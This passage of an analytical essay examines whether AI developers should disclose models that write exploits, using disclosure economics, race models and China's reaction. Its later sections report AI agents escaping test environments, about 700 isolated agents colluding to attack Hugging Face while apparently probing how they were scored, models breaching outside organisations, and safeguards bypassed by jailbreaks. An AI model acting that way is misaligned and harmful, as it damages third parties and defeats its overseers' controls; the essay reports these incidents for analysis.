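The claim about public pressure has the least evidence behind it. Because Anthropic publishes both a dashboard and a ledger, Garrity could point out that they gave different counts of fixed flaws. Nobody could check a silent developer in this way. It is much less clear that such criticism makes a company handle its model more carefully, since publicity doesn't give critics the power to change the company's decisions. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan he was most struck by how much everyone relied on the judgement of a few private actors who don't answer to the public.

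Public attention can also encourage developers to exaggerate. According to Nolan, some analysts dismissed the restricted releases of early 2026 as marketing hype. A company can gain customers by describing its model as too dangerous to release, regardless of its safeguards, and its rivals may hurry in response. A silent developer doesn't have that incentive. It may also face pressure that the public doesn't see, from a parliamentary committee, an auditor or a government customer.

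The two worst of the five harms from silence are that it prevents a response to the theft of a model and that it hides the stockpiling of serious flaws. Private disclosure can make up for much of the other three, but only for the people the developer chooses to tell.

### What silence tells an outsider

Even if a developer's silence did no harm itself, it might be a sign of something bad. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately studied a similar problem, in which sellers know more about their goods than buyers do. They showed that, under certain conditions, buyers can infer from a seller's silence that the goods are bad.

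Suppose every developer's safeguards have a grade from 0 to 100, all grades are equally common, and each developer can prove its own grade at no cost. If everyone stays silent, outsiders assume the average, which is 50, so developers with grades above 50 gain by proving them. Outsiders then know that the developers still silent average 25, so those with grades above 25 also disclose. The silent group's average drops to 12.5, and the process continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain from disclosure. Outsiders can then infer that a silent developer has the worst safeguards, a result economists call unraveling.

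Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that unraveling breaks down if outsiders don't know whether a silent party has something to disclose. Suppose only one developer in five has a dangerous model and a grade for its safeguards. The other four have no grade yet, and outsiders would guess 50 for each of them. A developer with a low grade can then stay silent and be mistaken for one with nothing to report.

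The developer will stay silent if its grade is below the average that outsiders assign to the whole silent group. At the cut-off grade, t, the two are equal. For every 100 developers, 80 have no grade and 20 × t/100 have a grade below t, with an average of t/2. This gives:

t = (80 × 50 + 20 × (t/100) × (t/2)) / (80 + 20 × t/100)

The solution is about 47. Nearly half of the developers that have a grade can therefore stay silent without looking worse than they are, so others can no longer treat silence as an admission of a bad grade.

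Dye's objection fits AI developers well. Outsiders often can't tell whether a firm has an exploit-generation toolkit, and a firm that has never run the right tests may not know either. The other conditions for unraveling are also doubtful. Claims about safeguards are hard to prove, and describing the safeguards fully might help an attacker get past them. Disclosure can also attract thieves, regulators and competitors. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that a cost of disclosure can stop unraveling even when everyone knows there is something to disclose.

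A company that sells AI to security teams wants customers to know that its model can write exploits, even though a regulator would see this as a reason to intervene. The same capability is more useful to an intelligence agency if it stays secret. An ordinary company's silence therefore suggests that it has no such capability, but an agency would be silent whether it had one or not.

### A worked example

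An example with invented numbers illustrates how much an outsider can learn. Of 500 developers, 100 have the capability. Of these, 70 are disciplined and disclose it 90% of the time, and 30 are undisciplined and disclose it 20% of the time. The 400 developers without the capability say nothing.

| | Disclose | Stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Disciplined, with the capability | 63 | 7 |
| Undisciplined, with the capability | 6 | 24 |
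| Without the capability | 0 | 400 |

Of the 31 silent developers with the capability, 24 (77%) are undisciplined. An outsider who knew only that a developer had the capability would have put the chance that it was undisciplined at 30%. On these assumptions, if an outsider knows that a developer has the capability, its silence is strong evidence of poor discipline.

Silence is a poor way to identify developers that have the capability. Only 31 of the 431 silent developers have it (about 7%), compared with 20% of all developers, so a silent developer is less likely than average to be capable. Only 24 of the 431 (under 6%) are both capable and undisciplined.

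The first of these results depends heavily on how often disciplined developers disclose. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Undisciplined, among silent developers with the capability | Chance that a silent developer has the capability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 7% |
| Disciplined developers disclose 50% of the time | 41% | 13% |
| Half the disciplined developers are agencies that never disclose | 38% | 14% |
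| Undisciplined developers disclose 60% of the time | 63% | 5% |
| Half of all developers have the capability | 77% | 24% |
| Nine in ten developers have the capability | 77% | 74% |

If undisciplined developers announce their models for publicity, silence becomes a weaker sign that a developer is undisciplined, and disclosure becomes a weaker sign that it is disciplined. In the original example, about 9% of the developers that disclose are undisciplined. That share rises to 22% if undisciplined developers disclose 60% of the time.

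Careful developers don't always publicize their work widely. Google's AI agent Big Sleep was reporting zero-days in real software as early as 2024, as Lbath and colleagues note, with much less publicity than Mythos Preview received. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex with identity checks for cyber work two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and few people outside the field noticed. Someone who follows only the headlines could easily have thought both companies were silent, though neither really was.

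In the example, an observer who misses many quiet disclosures effectively uses too low a disclosure rate for disciplined developers. Suppose the observer sees disclosures from only half of the disciplined developers with the capability, but misses none from the undisciplined ones. Then 41% of the developers that look silent are undisciplined, and most are disciplined. Before treating silence as a bad sign, an outsider should check the company's technical reports, security advisories and access terms.

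The inference is even weaker for intelligence agencies. If careful and careless agencies both disclose nothing, outsiders can't use silence to tell them apart. It would be a mistake to apply the 77% figure to the NSA, Britain's GCHQ or a Chinese state programme. Outsiders would need other evidence of how careful an agency is, such as past leaks, the strength of legal oversight, or how often it reports flaws to software makers.

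The last two rows of the table suggest that outsiders can learn far more about a developer's capability from its chips, staff and existing models than from its silence. When nine in ten comparable developers have the capability, a silent one has a 74% chance of having it. A firm that has built one of the world's strongest coding models and says nothing about hacking therefore deserves much more suspicion than an equally silent small firm.

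## How announcements change what rivals do

When a developer announces a new hacking capability, rival states and firms may conclude that it is possible and valuable, and that they need to hurry. A careful developer's openness could then do harm by leading a less careful one to reach the same capability sooner.

### What a rival can learn

An announcement can reveal that a capability exists, how well it performs, or how the developer built it.

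When a developer announces a capability, its rivals learn that the work can succeed. This helps them most when experts doubt that anyone can do it. It probably helped little in April 2026, because OpenAI and other developers were already moving toward the same capability. The news may still have prompted some firms to test their models for a skill they hadn't looked for.

Performance figures give a rival a target and an idea of how far behind it is. The Decoder reports that Jie Tang, the founder of Z.ai, expected in June that a Chinese "Mythos"-class model would arrive before the first quarter of 2027. He was measuring Chinese progress against an American product announced less than three months earlier. A target like this can change what a firm spends money on, but engineers still have to work out how to reach it.

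Information about the method speeds up a rival most, because it lets the rival skip experiments. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the example of nuclear fission. Physicists in several countries published major findings in open journals while a bomb still seemed far off. American scientists began to conceal their results around 1940, when success looked closer.

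Anthropic disclosed little technical detail beyond a description of its simple harness. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends much the same approach for weapons, in which a state shows what its forces can do but keeps the technical data secret.

### Race models

An announcement could make rivals take more risks even if it reveals no methods. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this for teams racing to build the first powerful AI.

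Each team has a capability x, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, with all values equally likely. It chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Here e stands for enmity, and when e is 1, a team thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

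Suppose there are two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 2. If each team knows only its own capability, x, and expects the other to reason the same way, it does best by setting its level of precautions, s, to x/2. If each knows both capabilities, the weaker team has nothing to lose by dropping all its precautions, so it does. The stronger team then stays ahead only if its precautions slow it by no more than its lead, so it sets s equal to the gap in capability, up to a maximum of 1.

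| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk of disaster if each knows only its own | Risk if each knows both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 and 0.6 | 10% | 0% |
| 1.5 and 1.2 | 25% | 70% |
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 75% | 60% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 33% | 42% |

When teams know each other's capabilities, a team with a long lead feels less pressure to cut precautions, but a close race becomes much more dangerous. In this example, if neither team knew even its own capability, both would choose complete safety because cutting precautions would gain them too little. Armstrong and colleagues call this general pattern "the curse of too much information".

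Knowing more about rivals doesn't always raise the risk, even in the paper's model. With enmity e = 0.5 and µ = 1, the average risk is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when each knows both teams' capabilities. Less hostile rivals have less reason to take risks when they learn that the race is close.

Because research involves luck, Emery-Xu and colleagues changed the assumption that the team with the best score always wins. In their version, a team whose score is higher by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A team that leads by 0.3 wins 57% of the time if m is 1, 86% if m is 6, and almost always if m is 20. When m is low, cutting precautions improves a team's chance of winning only slightly, so even close rivals have less reason to cut them. In one set of calculations with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities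 was safer than private knowledge when m was below about 6.

For example, during the Cold War, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He hoped that the Americans would give up the race, but he didn't back up the claim, and the US Air Force wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had built 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union four. The Americans had over 1,000 by 1965.

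A real demonstration can start a race too. The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States, which had neglected its own programme, launched a satellite four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race, because its rivals didn't know how far it had got. Emery-Xu and colleagues use these cases to illustrate their model rather than test it. Few of South Africa's neighbours could have joined a nuclear race anyway.

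No one wins the race to build hacking toolkits for good. Anthropic's lead didn't stop OpenAI or Z.ai from catching up at browser exploits within months, which suggests that decisiveness is low and that knowing about rivals' progress should usually reduce risk. But a government that expects the first state with a model this capable to dominate the others will cut corners as if decisiveness were high.

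In both basic models, only the winner can cause a disaster, but in practice any developer of a toolkit can lose control of it. Emery-Xu and colleagues also modeled the case where the loser's precautions matter. Each side then takes fewer precautions, because it bears the full burden of taking them but shares the benefit with its rival. This makes the race more dangerous, whatever the rivals know about each other.

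### Revealing a weapon without losing it

A state whose weapon depends on secrecy has to decide whether to reveal it. It can't frighten a rival with a hidden weapon, but if it proves that the weapon exists, the rival may work out how to neutralise it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) uses the film *Dr. Strangelove* to explain this problem. In the film, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if the United States attacks, but keeps it secret, so the machine deters nobody.

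They suggest that before revealing a secret capability, a state should consider how easily it could replace it and how easily its rival could counter it. In the 1960s the United States kept secret its ability to track Soviet missile submarines, because it had no other source of such good warning of a major war and feared that the Soviet Union would respond with quieter submarines. A spy ring eventually gave the secret away. By the 1980s the United States had recovered much of the ability it lost, and its admirals spoke about it more openly. In International Security's podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), Long explains that the admirals had become confident that Soviet shipyards would struggle to build quiet submarines, even if the Soviets knew why they needed them.

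By this reasoning, a state should hide an exploit because one patch can make it useless. But a model that keeps finding new flaws stays useful after any single patch, so an agency could admit to having a toolkit without losing much military advantage, as long as it kept the individual exploits secret.

States can also show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. Green and Long believe that the United States did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, when it let the Soviet Union learn that the aircraft were effective but fed it misleading technical information. Tests such as ExploitBench offer a more honest way to do this. They use patched flaws, so a good score shows that a model can write exploits but doesn't reveal one that still works on updated software.

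Chapman (2025), in *Are New Defense Companies Giving Away Sensitive Info Through Marketing?*, worries that new defence firms undermine deterrence by saying too much about their products. An AI company that announces a hacking capability gains customers, but its government suffers most of the harm if a rival responds by speeding up its own programme.

### Why defence can look like attack

Rivals may feel threatened even if the developer only wants to help defenders. ISSF's *Roundtable 10-6* defines the security dilemma as a situation in which one state's efforts to protect itself frighten other states, which then feel they have to respond.

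In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, Buchanan argues that hacking makes this worse. A targeted cyber attack takes a lot of preparation, so a state that wants the option of attacking in a war has to break into the other side's networks well beforehand. States also break in to protect themselves. For example, Buchanan describes how the NSA got into five computers that Chinese hackers were using and found the hackers' tools and a list of their future targets. The victim of such a break-in can't easily tell whether the intruder is watching or preparing an attack, because the same access often allows both.

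Buchanan's argument applies only partly to Project Glasswing, because searching software for flaws doesn't require breaking into anyone's network. But the searcher's intentions are as hard to judge as an intruder's. Chinese organisations use much of the same software as American ones. If an American company finds a serious flaw in it, the company can report the flaw or pass it to an intelligence agency, and Beijing can't check which it did. China's 48-hour reporting rule gives Americans the same reason to distrust Chinese companies.

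Published fixes are less ambiguous than promises, and a rival worried about hidden flaws should find them more reassuring. A Firefox user in Shanghai gets the same security updates as one in Chicago, so once Glasswing fixes a flaw, an American agency can no longer use it against an updated Chinese computer.

### How China reacted

Chinese commentators responded within weeks. In April the state-run Global Times published Ma's article *全球紧张“AI挖漏洞”,中国提供新方案* ("The world is nervous about AI finding vulnerabilities, and China offers a new solution"). Ma described Mythos as a double-edged sword that could find hidden flaws but also make attacks much easier.

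The strongest reaction came from Zhou Hongyi of 360, who presented Tulongfeng at a conference in Beijing on 24 June. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that Zhou called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that was too dangerous for China to leave solely in American hands. The Decoder quotes him as saying China needed an "equivalent strategic deterrent capability".

Zhou also warned of "one-sided transparency", in which Americans could search Chinese systems for flaws while China had nothing comparable. He cited the US government's order to stop foreigners from using Fable 5, which was still in force when he spoke, as proof that Washington wanted a monopoly. He was therefore objecting as much to China's exclusion as to the announcement. He could not have made the same argument if Anthropic had announced Mythos and sold it to Chinese companies, though the company would have had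 other reasons not to do that.

In September, Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, wrote in the journal of the country's internet regulator that Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber were signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). He warned that some countries could now quickly find many flaws and combine them into attacks on China's critical infrastructure. He didn't claim that anyone had used either model against China, and he didn't discuss China's own hacking.

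Chen listed six AI risks, including cyber attacks, and discussed the threat to political security first. He also criticised foreign export controls and closed models and called AI an "international public good". Chinese officials and companies already had reasons to say all this, since China's developers publish open-weight models and want other countries to use them.

### Cause or justification

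These statements show that the announcement alarmed influential people in China, or at least that they found it useful to sound alarmed. The statements are poor evidence that the announcement made Chinese developers work faster.

Much of the work was already under way before the Mythos announcement. The Chinese group GTG-1002 was using Claude for break-ins months earlier. In April 2026, 360 was already claiming that AI had found nearly 1,000 vulnerabilities, using a system that probably took more than a few weeks to build. In The News International's *New AI weapon?*, Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey said 360's tool showed that "these things are going to come out anyway".

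Zhou had a commercial interest in calling for a Chinese system. Trivium China's *Zhou Hongyi pitches a “Chinese Mythos”* (2026) notes that he promoted his own company's system in the same speech. An American threat is also a good argument for a Chinese security budget, and Zhou had an audience in government. The Straits Times' *China’s 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) reports that he sits on China's top political advisory body.

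If officials used the Mythos announcement to justify giving 360 or Z.ai more chips or larger contracts, then it sped up Chinese progress, even if the projects began before it. Nobody outside China has published budgets or training schedules that would show whether this happened.

The timing of GLM-5.3 doesn't suggest that the Mythos announcement had a dramatic effect, because the model came out within the range of lags that AISI had measured for earlier open-weight models. A smaller effect could easily go unnoticed within that range. Z.ai would also have had time to add exploit-writing tasks to the last stage of training after reading about Mythos.

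Silence might not have delayed the Chinese reaction for long. News of Mythos had already leaked in March, and dozens of organisations were about to start using the model. A state agency with no customers could have kept its model secret for longer.

An announcement probably changes more minds when it contradicts what people believe. According to the Hoover Institution (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek shocked American policymakers when it unveiled its AI in 2025, because they had assumed that China could not build competitive models at scale. Chinese developers, by contrast, already knew that American models were ahead.

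### Whether nuclear-style deterrence can work

Zhou argued that nuclear war has never happened because both sides had the weapons and deterred each other, and that deterrence works the same way in cybersecurity. Deterrence works only if an attacker believes that the victim will know who attacked and can retaliate hard.

A toolkit makes the first condition easier to meet than a stockpile of exploits does. A state can prove its model's skill by letting outsiders test it on old flaws, and it may be able to replace any exploit that a rival patches. But a model can't replace the secret access that a state needs inside a power company or a ministry. If defenders discover the state's hackers, they can shut them out, and the state may need months to get back in. A government therefore can't be as sure that it could retaliate by hacking as it can be with missiles on hidden submarines.

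Demonstrating the capability in a crisis would achieve little. Long says in the podcast that a rival might back down, fix the flaws it had just learned about, and return to the dispute two years later.

It is also harder to identify who carried out a cyberattack than who launched a missile. Governments eventually named the states they held responsible for WannaCry and NotPetya, so an attacker can't count on staying anonymous. But if a dozen states and criminal groups have downloaded GLM-5.3, signs of that model in an attack would do little to identify the attacker.

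For years, China and the United States have accused each other of hacking critical infrastructure, and the ability to retaliate in kind has not stopped either from spying. It may have discouraged the most destructive attacks, but fear of military or economic retaliation would explain their absence just as well.

The analogy also leaves out the best response to a hacking tool, which is to repair the software. Governments have no equivalent way to protect their cities from a nuclear bomb. If China used a model like Mythos to find and fix flaws in its own systems, that would reduce the one-sided transparency Zhou complained about, whether or not China could threaten the United States in return.

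### When disclosure calms a rival

Disclosure is most likely to calm a rival that has overestimated the developer. Albert Einstein, who had encouraged the American atomic bomb programme, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known Germany would fail to build one. Khrushchev's boast suggests that the disclosure also has to be believable. A test by AISI could reassure a nervous government in a way that 360's unverified claims about Tulongfeng can't.

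A rival that learns it is far behind may also give up, but only if it can tolerate losing. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a wide gap reduced risk between mild competitors and increased it between bitter ones. The leader can make losing easier to accept by offering something in return. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a bargain in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. In a similar bargain over hacking toolkits, the leader could share software fixes and defensive tools.

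An announcement is most likely to spur a rival that is close behind, thinks a small lead will be decisive, and expects to be shut out. All of this was at least partly true of China in April 2026. Its best open-weight models were several months behind, Zhou spoke of a weapon that could change the whole balance between attack and defence, and Anthropic didn't sell to Chinese customers. The announcement probably did little extra damage because Chinese developers were already working towards similar capabilities. It would have been much riskier if Anthropic had published its training methods, or if nobody else had been working on anything like it.

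## How developers differ in discipline and in disclosure

Several developers can now build models that write exploits, so the risk depends partly on how carefully each developer handles its models. Outsiders can check whether a developer publishes tests of its models' hacking skills, has outside testers examine them before release, limits their hacking functions, keeps the parameters of its strongest models private, and reports accidents involving its own models.

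In this table, "No" means the developer's own actions show that it doesn't do this. "Not known" means there is no clear public evidence, so the developer may be doing it privately.

| Developer | Publishes hacking tests | Outside tests before release | Limits hacking functions | Keeps strongest parameters private | Reports its own accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
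| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Not known |
| Meta | For some models | Not known | Not known | Partly | Yes |
| xAI | For some models | Not known | Not known | Yes | Not known |
| Moonshot | Scores only | Not known | Not in Kimi K3; partly in K3.1 Pro | No | Not known |
| Z.ai | Not known | Not known | Claims to, for GLM-5.3 | No | Not known |
| DeepSeek | Not known | Not known | Weakly, in 2025 tests | No | Not known |
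| Alibaba | Not known | Not known | Not known | Partly | Not known |
| 360 | Unverified claims | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |

A "yes" can cover quite different practices. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations. The Standard's *OpenAI announces restricted-access cybersecurity model* reports that OpenAI's access programme covered thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, although only its highest tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI objected to having anyone "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and wanted to verify users' identities automatically. Limiting access to a small group makes users easier to watch but leaves out more people who can repair software.

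Outside testing before release is fairly new. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* describes the American and British institutes' first joint test of a model, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in November 2024. The model sometimes gave answers that its safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to such tests voluntarily.

Safeguards also vary in strength. In December 2025, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology reported that the AI Security Institute could get past the protections of every system it had tested (*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). Finding a general way around them took minutes with one generation of models and several hours with the next. The International AI Safety Report (2025), an assessment by more than 100 experts, found that the number of companies with a risk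 management framework had more than doubled that year, but nobody knew how well the frameworks worked.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common way around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. The announcement quoted the US commerce secretary celebrating American dominance, so the agency had a political reason to stress the gap, but a difference this large is hard to explain by bias alone. The tests covered models from 2025 and don't show how DeepSeek's newer ones behave.

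A developer that publishes a model's parameters can also report less misuse, because it can't see what people do with downloaded copies. Moonshot put restrictions in Kimi K3's licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, but a licence won't deter a foreign spy agency.

However, outsiders can test a published model without its developer's cooperation, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. An undisciplined developer that publishes its model can therefore give outsiders better evidence of what the model can do than a careful developer of closed models does.

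### What the transparency and safety scores measure

Two indices turn this kind of comparison into scores. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on whether they disclose each of 100 items, such as where their training data came from, how much computing power they used, and how people use the finished model. Each disclosure earns one point, even if it reveals poor practice.

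IBM scored 95, far ahead of Anthropic at 46, Google at 41, OpenAI at 35, DeepSeek at 32, Meta at 31, Alibaba at 26 and xAI at 14. The scores don't divide neatly by country, since DeepSeek was three points behind OpenAI and well ahead of xAI. They also don't measure openness about hacking well, because most of the questions are about other subjects. IBM doesn't build models that rival Mythos, and it can reveal a great deal about its models without helping an attacker.

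The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns against risks from advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. The institute collects public documents and companies' survey answers, and a panel of experts grades each company in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms, governance and information sharing. In the Winter 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. Meta, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek got a D, and Alibaba got a D−.

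These grades mix discipline with transparency. The panel can give credit only for precautions it has evidence of, so a careful developer that says nothing will get a low grade. The institute's campaigning may also influence which questions it asks, though the experts give the grades.

Both editions came out in December 2025, before Mythos Preview. Seven months later, agents from OpenAI, which had one of the two best safety grades, broke into another company.

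### Kimi K3's safeguards

Kimi K3 is the clearest recent case of weak safeguards in a Chinese model. UK AISI and CAISI found that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack a simulated company network. They published the finding on 23 July, before Moonshot released the model's parameters, so Moonshot could still have blocked such requests.

The assessment gives no refusal rate, so it doesn't show how K3 responds to dangerous requests in general. It also doesn't compare K3's safeguards with the American models' safeguards, which the testers had switched off. OpenAI's own figures suggest that the standard GPT-5.6 Sol would have refused most requests of this kind.

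Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes tests on a copy of K3 that Irregular ran itself, outside Moonshot's control. The model did well on short hacking tasks and was particularly good at turning partial access into a complete attack. K3's lack of resistance therefore matters even though the model could not complete the browser exploits in the July tests.

Results also depend on who runs the model. In a one-person audit, Agarwal (2026) compared K3 on Moonshot's own service, which had a filter, with a copy hosted by another company without one. The results differed considerably, but the set-ups also differed in whether the model reasoned before answering, so the comparison can't isolate the filter's effect. It is still a reason not to judge a downloaded model by how the developer's hosted version behaves.

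During Frontier Security's test, K3 escaped onto the internet from an environment that AISI had built. The Straits Times' *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* reports that Moonshot did not immediately comment. Yaron Singer, who heads Frontier Security, said the missing guardrails made K3 "a very good hacking model", but missing guardrails make a model more willing to hack, not more skilled at it. K3 did less harm than some American models, which had attacked outside organisations after leaving their test environments. Whoever built or ran the test environment is also partly responsible for K3's escape.

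### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October and said it had deliberately limited the model's hacking skills. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the training data and the reinforcement-learning tasks, but kept the model's general coding skills. Moonshot said it did not want to publish parameters that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

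Unlike a filter, this precaution can't simply be switched off. Someone who wanted the missing skill would have to train the model themselves.

The evidence that Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills comes from xdev-bench-hard, a test Moonshot designed and ran itself, in which models find and exploit flaws in real software. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives most of the scores, and ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* adds the one for GLM-5.3. All five scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 21, which suggests that the test is very small.

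| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there are 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% | 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

If the test has 21 tasks, removing the data lowered the model's score by two tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. The released model still solved ten more than Kimi K3. Moonshot "cut" the model's hacking skills only relative to a version it never released, and people who moved from K3 to K3.1 Pro got a model that was much better at hacking.

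One reason may be that Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on its earlier model, Kimi K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more post-training, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks. Unless Moonshot also redid the earlier training, K3.1 Pro kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking.

The result also supports the idea that exploit skill comes with general coding ability. Ten of the twelve extra tasks that the uncut version solved could be solved without the removed data. If the test is reliable and Moonshot removed the data thoroughly, a developer that keeps training better coding models can't limit their hacking skill much by leaving out hacking material.

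Moonshot's scores on public tests look more worrying still. By the company's own figures, K3.1 Pro, a model with deliberately reduced hacking skills, outscored Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld in April. ITHome's copy of Moonshot's results gives K3.1 Pro 74.7% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.3 54.4%, while CAISI had given Mythos Preview 57.2%. On ExploitGym, K3.1 Pro scored 20.7%, and Cheng and colleagues' count for Mythos Preview works out to 17.5%. Different testers may have used different set-ups, and a model can score high on ExploitBench without producing complete exploits.

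Whether Moonshot kept its promise depends on which frontier it meant. K3.1 Pro is behind the best closed models (GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench in the same results), so it did not extend the frontier for all models. Not extending that frontier is very easy for a developer that trails the leaders. If Moonshot meant the frontier for open-weight models, the main evidence that it kept its promise is that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat K3.1 Pro by one task on the in-house test. The results include no ExploitBench score for DeepSeek's model.

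The Indian Express and Constantin both noted at the announcement that nobody had independently verified the figures. Moonshot published the weights anyway, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November. Outsiders can now measure the released model, but they can't check what Moonshot cut, or measure the effect of the cuts without the uncut version. NVIDIA notes on its Kimi K3 page that Moonshot's documentation does not disclose the specific datasets used in K3's main training.

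OpenAI ran a more demanding test before publishing its open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers trained the model on hacking puzzles, as an attacker would, to make it as capable as possible. They then compared it with other open and closed models. The same test on K3.1 Pro would show how easily somebody could restore the skills that Moonshot removed.

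Moonshot still deserves some credit for acknowledging the danger, trying a precaution that users can't simply switch off, and publishing results showing that the precaution had only a modest effect.

### Risk evaluations from Shanghai

Chinese institutions also vary in how much they disclose about dangerous capabilities. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, publishes detailed risk evaluations. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) covers cyber attacks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. The researchers selected 13 models, eight of them Chinese, including models from Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and ByteDance. The American models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

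For cyber attacks, they separated the help a model gives a human hacker from the attacks it can carry out alone. They used hacking puzzles to measure the help. To measure the attacks, they extended an existing test to 32 simulated environments, where a model has to work through an attack from finding a flaw to using it. They also tried strengthening systems by having one set of agents attack while another defends.

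Models with stronger general reasoning did better on the puzzles, but they consistently failed tasks that needed long planning or difficult analysis of compiled programs. They tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, because they were bad at recovering from mistakes. Liu and colleagues stopped collecting models on 31 January. Mythos Preview, which could plan and correct itself over long attacks, appeared just over two months later.

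The evaluations show that a prominent Chinese institute takes these risks seriously and is willing to publish test results for Chinese and American models side by side. They provide much less information about the developers. An outside test of a Moonshot model doesn't reveal what Moonshot knew before releasing it, just as CAISI's tests don't make Z.ai more open.

### American agents in other people's systems

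In 2026, the American companies that disclosed the most also had the most serious known accidents. The table lists the dates of incidents in which their models entered outside systems.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Break-in on 16 July; OpenAI's role by about the end of July |
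| Anthropic's models enter three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
| A fourth Anthropic incident | Unclear | By early September | Early September |
| Meta's models enter outside systems | Unclear | By August | By August |

Hugging Face announced the first break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own evaluation, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face for up to three days, and OpenAI took another week to work out that they were responsible.

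METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, investigated the incident. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, so this was a failure of OpenAI's controls rather than misuse by a customer.

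OpenAI was much better at disclosure afterwards. It published its technical report on 26 August, the same day that METR and Redwood Research published separate reports. The three reports gave other developers far more to learn from than a short admission would have, but they came too late to protect Hugging Face in July.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the evaluations went back to April and that one incident affected 15 systems. The public therefore learned of the earliest cases up to four months late. It is less clear when Anthropic discovered the breaches or when it told the organisations.

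Anthropic announced three more break-ins ten days after OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. Anthropic may have checked its old evaluations because of OpenAI's accident, in which case OpenAI's openness helped reveal the break-ins, or it may already have been investigating. In early September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which Reuters mentioned in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

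The Straits Times lists Meta with OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that had reported such breaches by the time of K3's escape.

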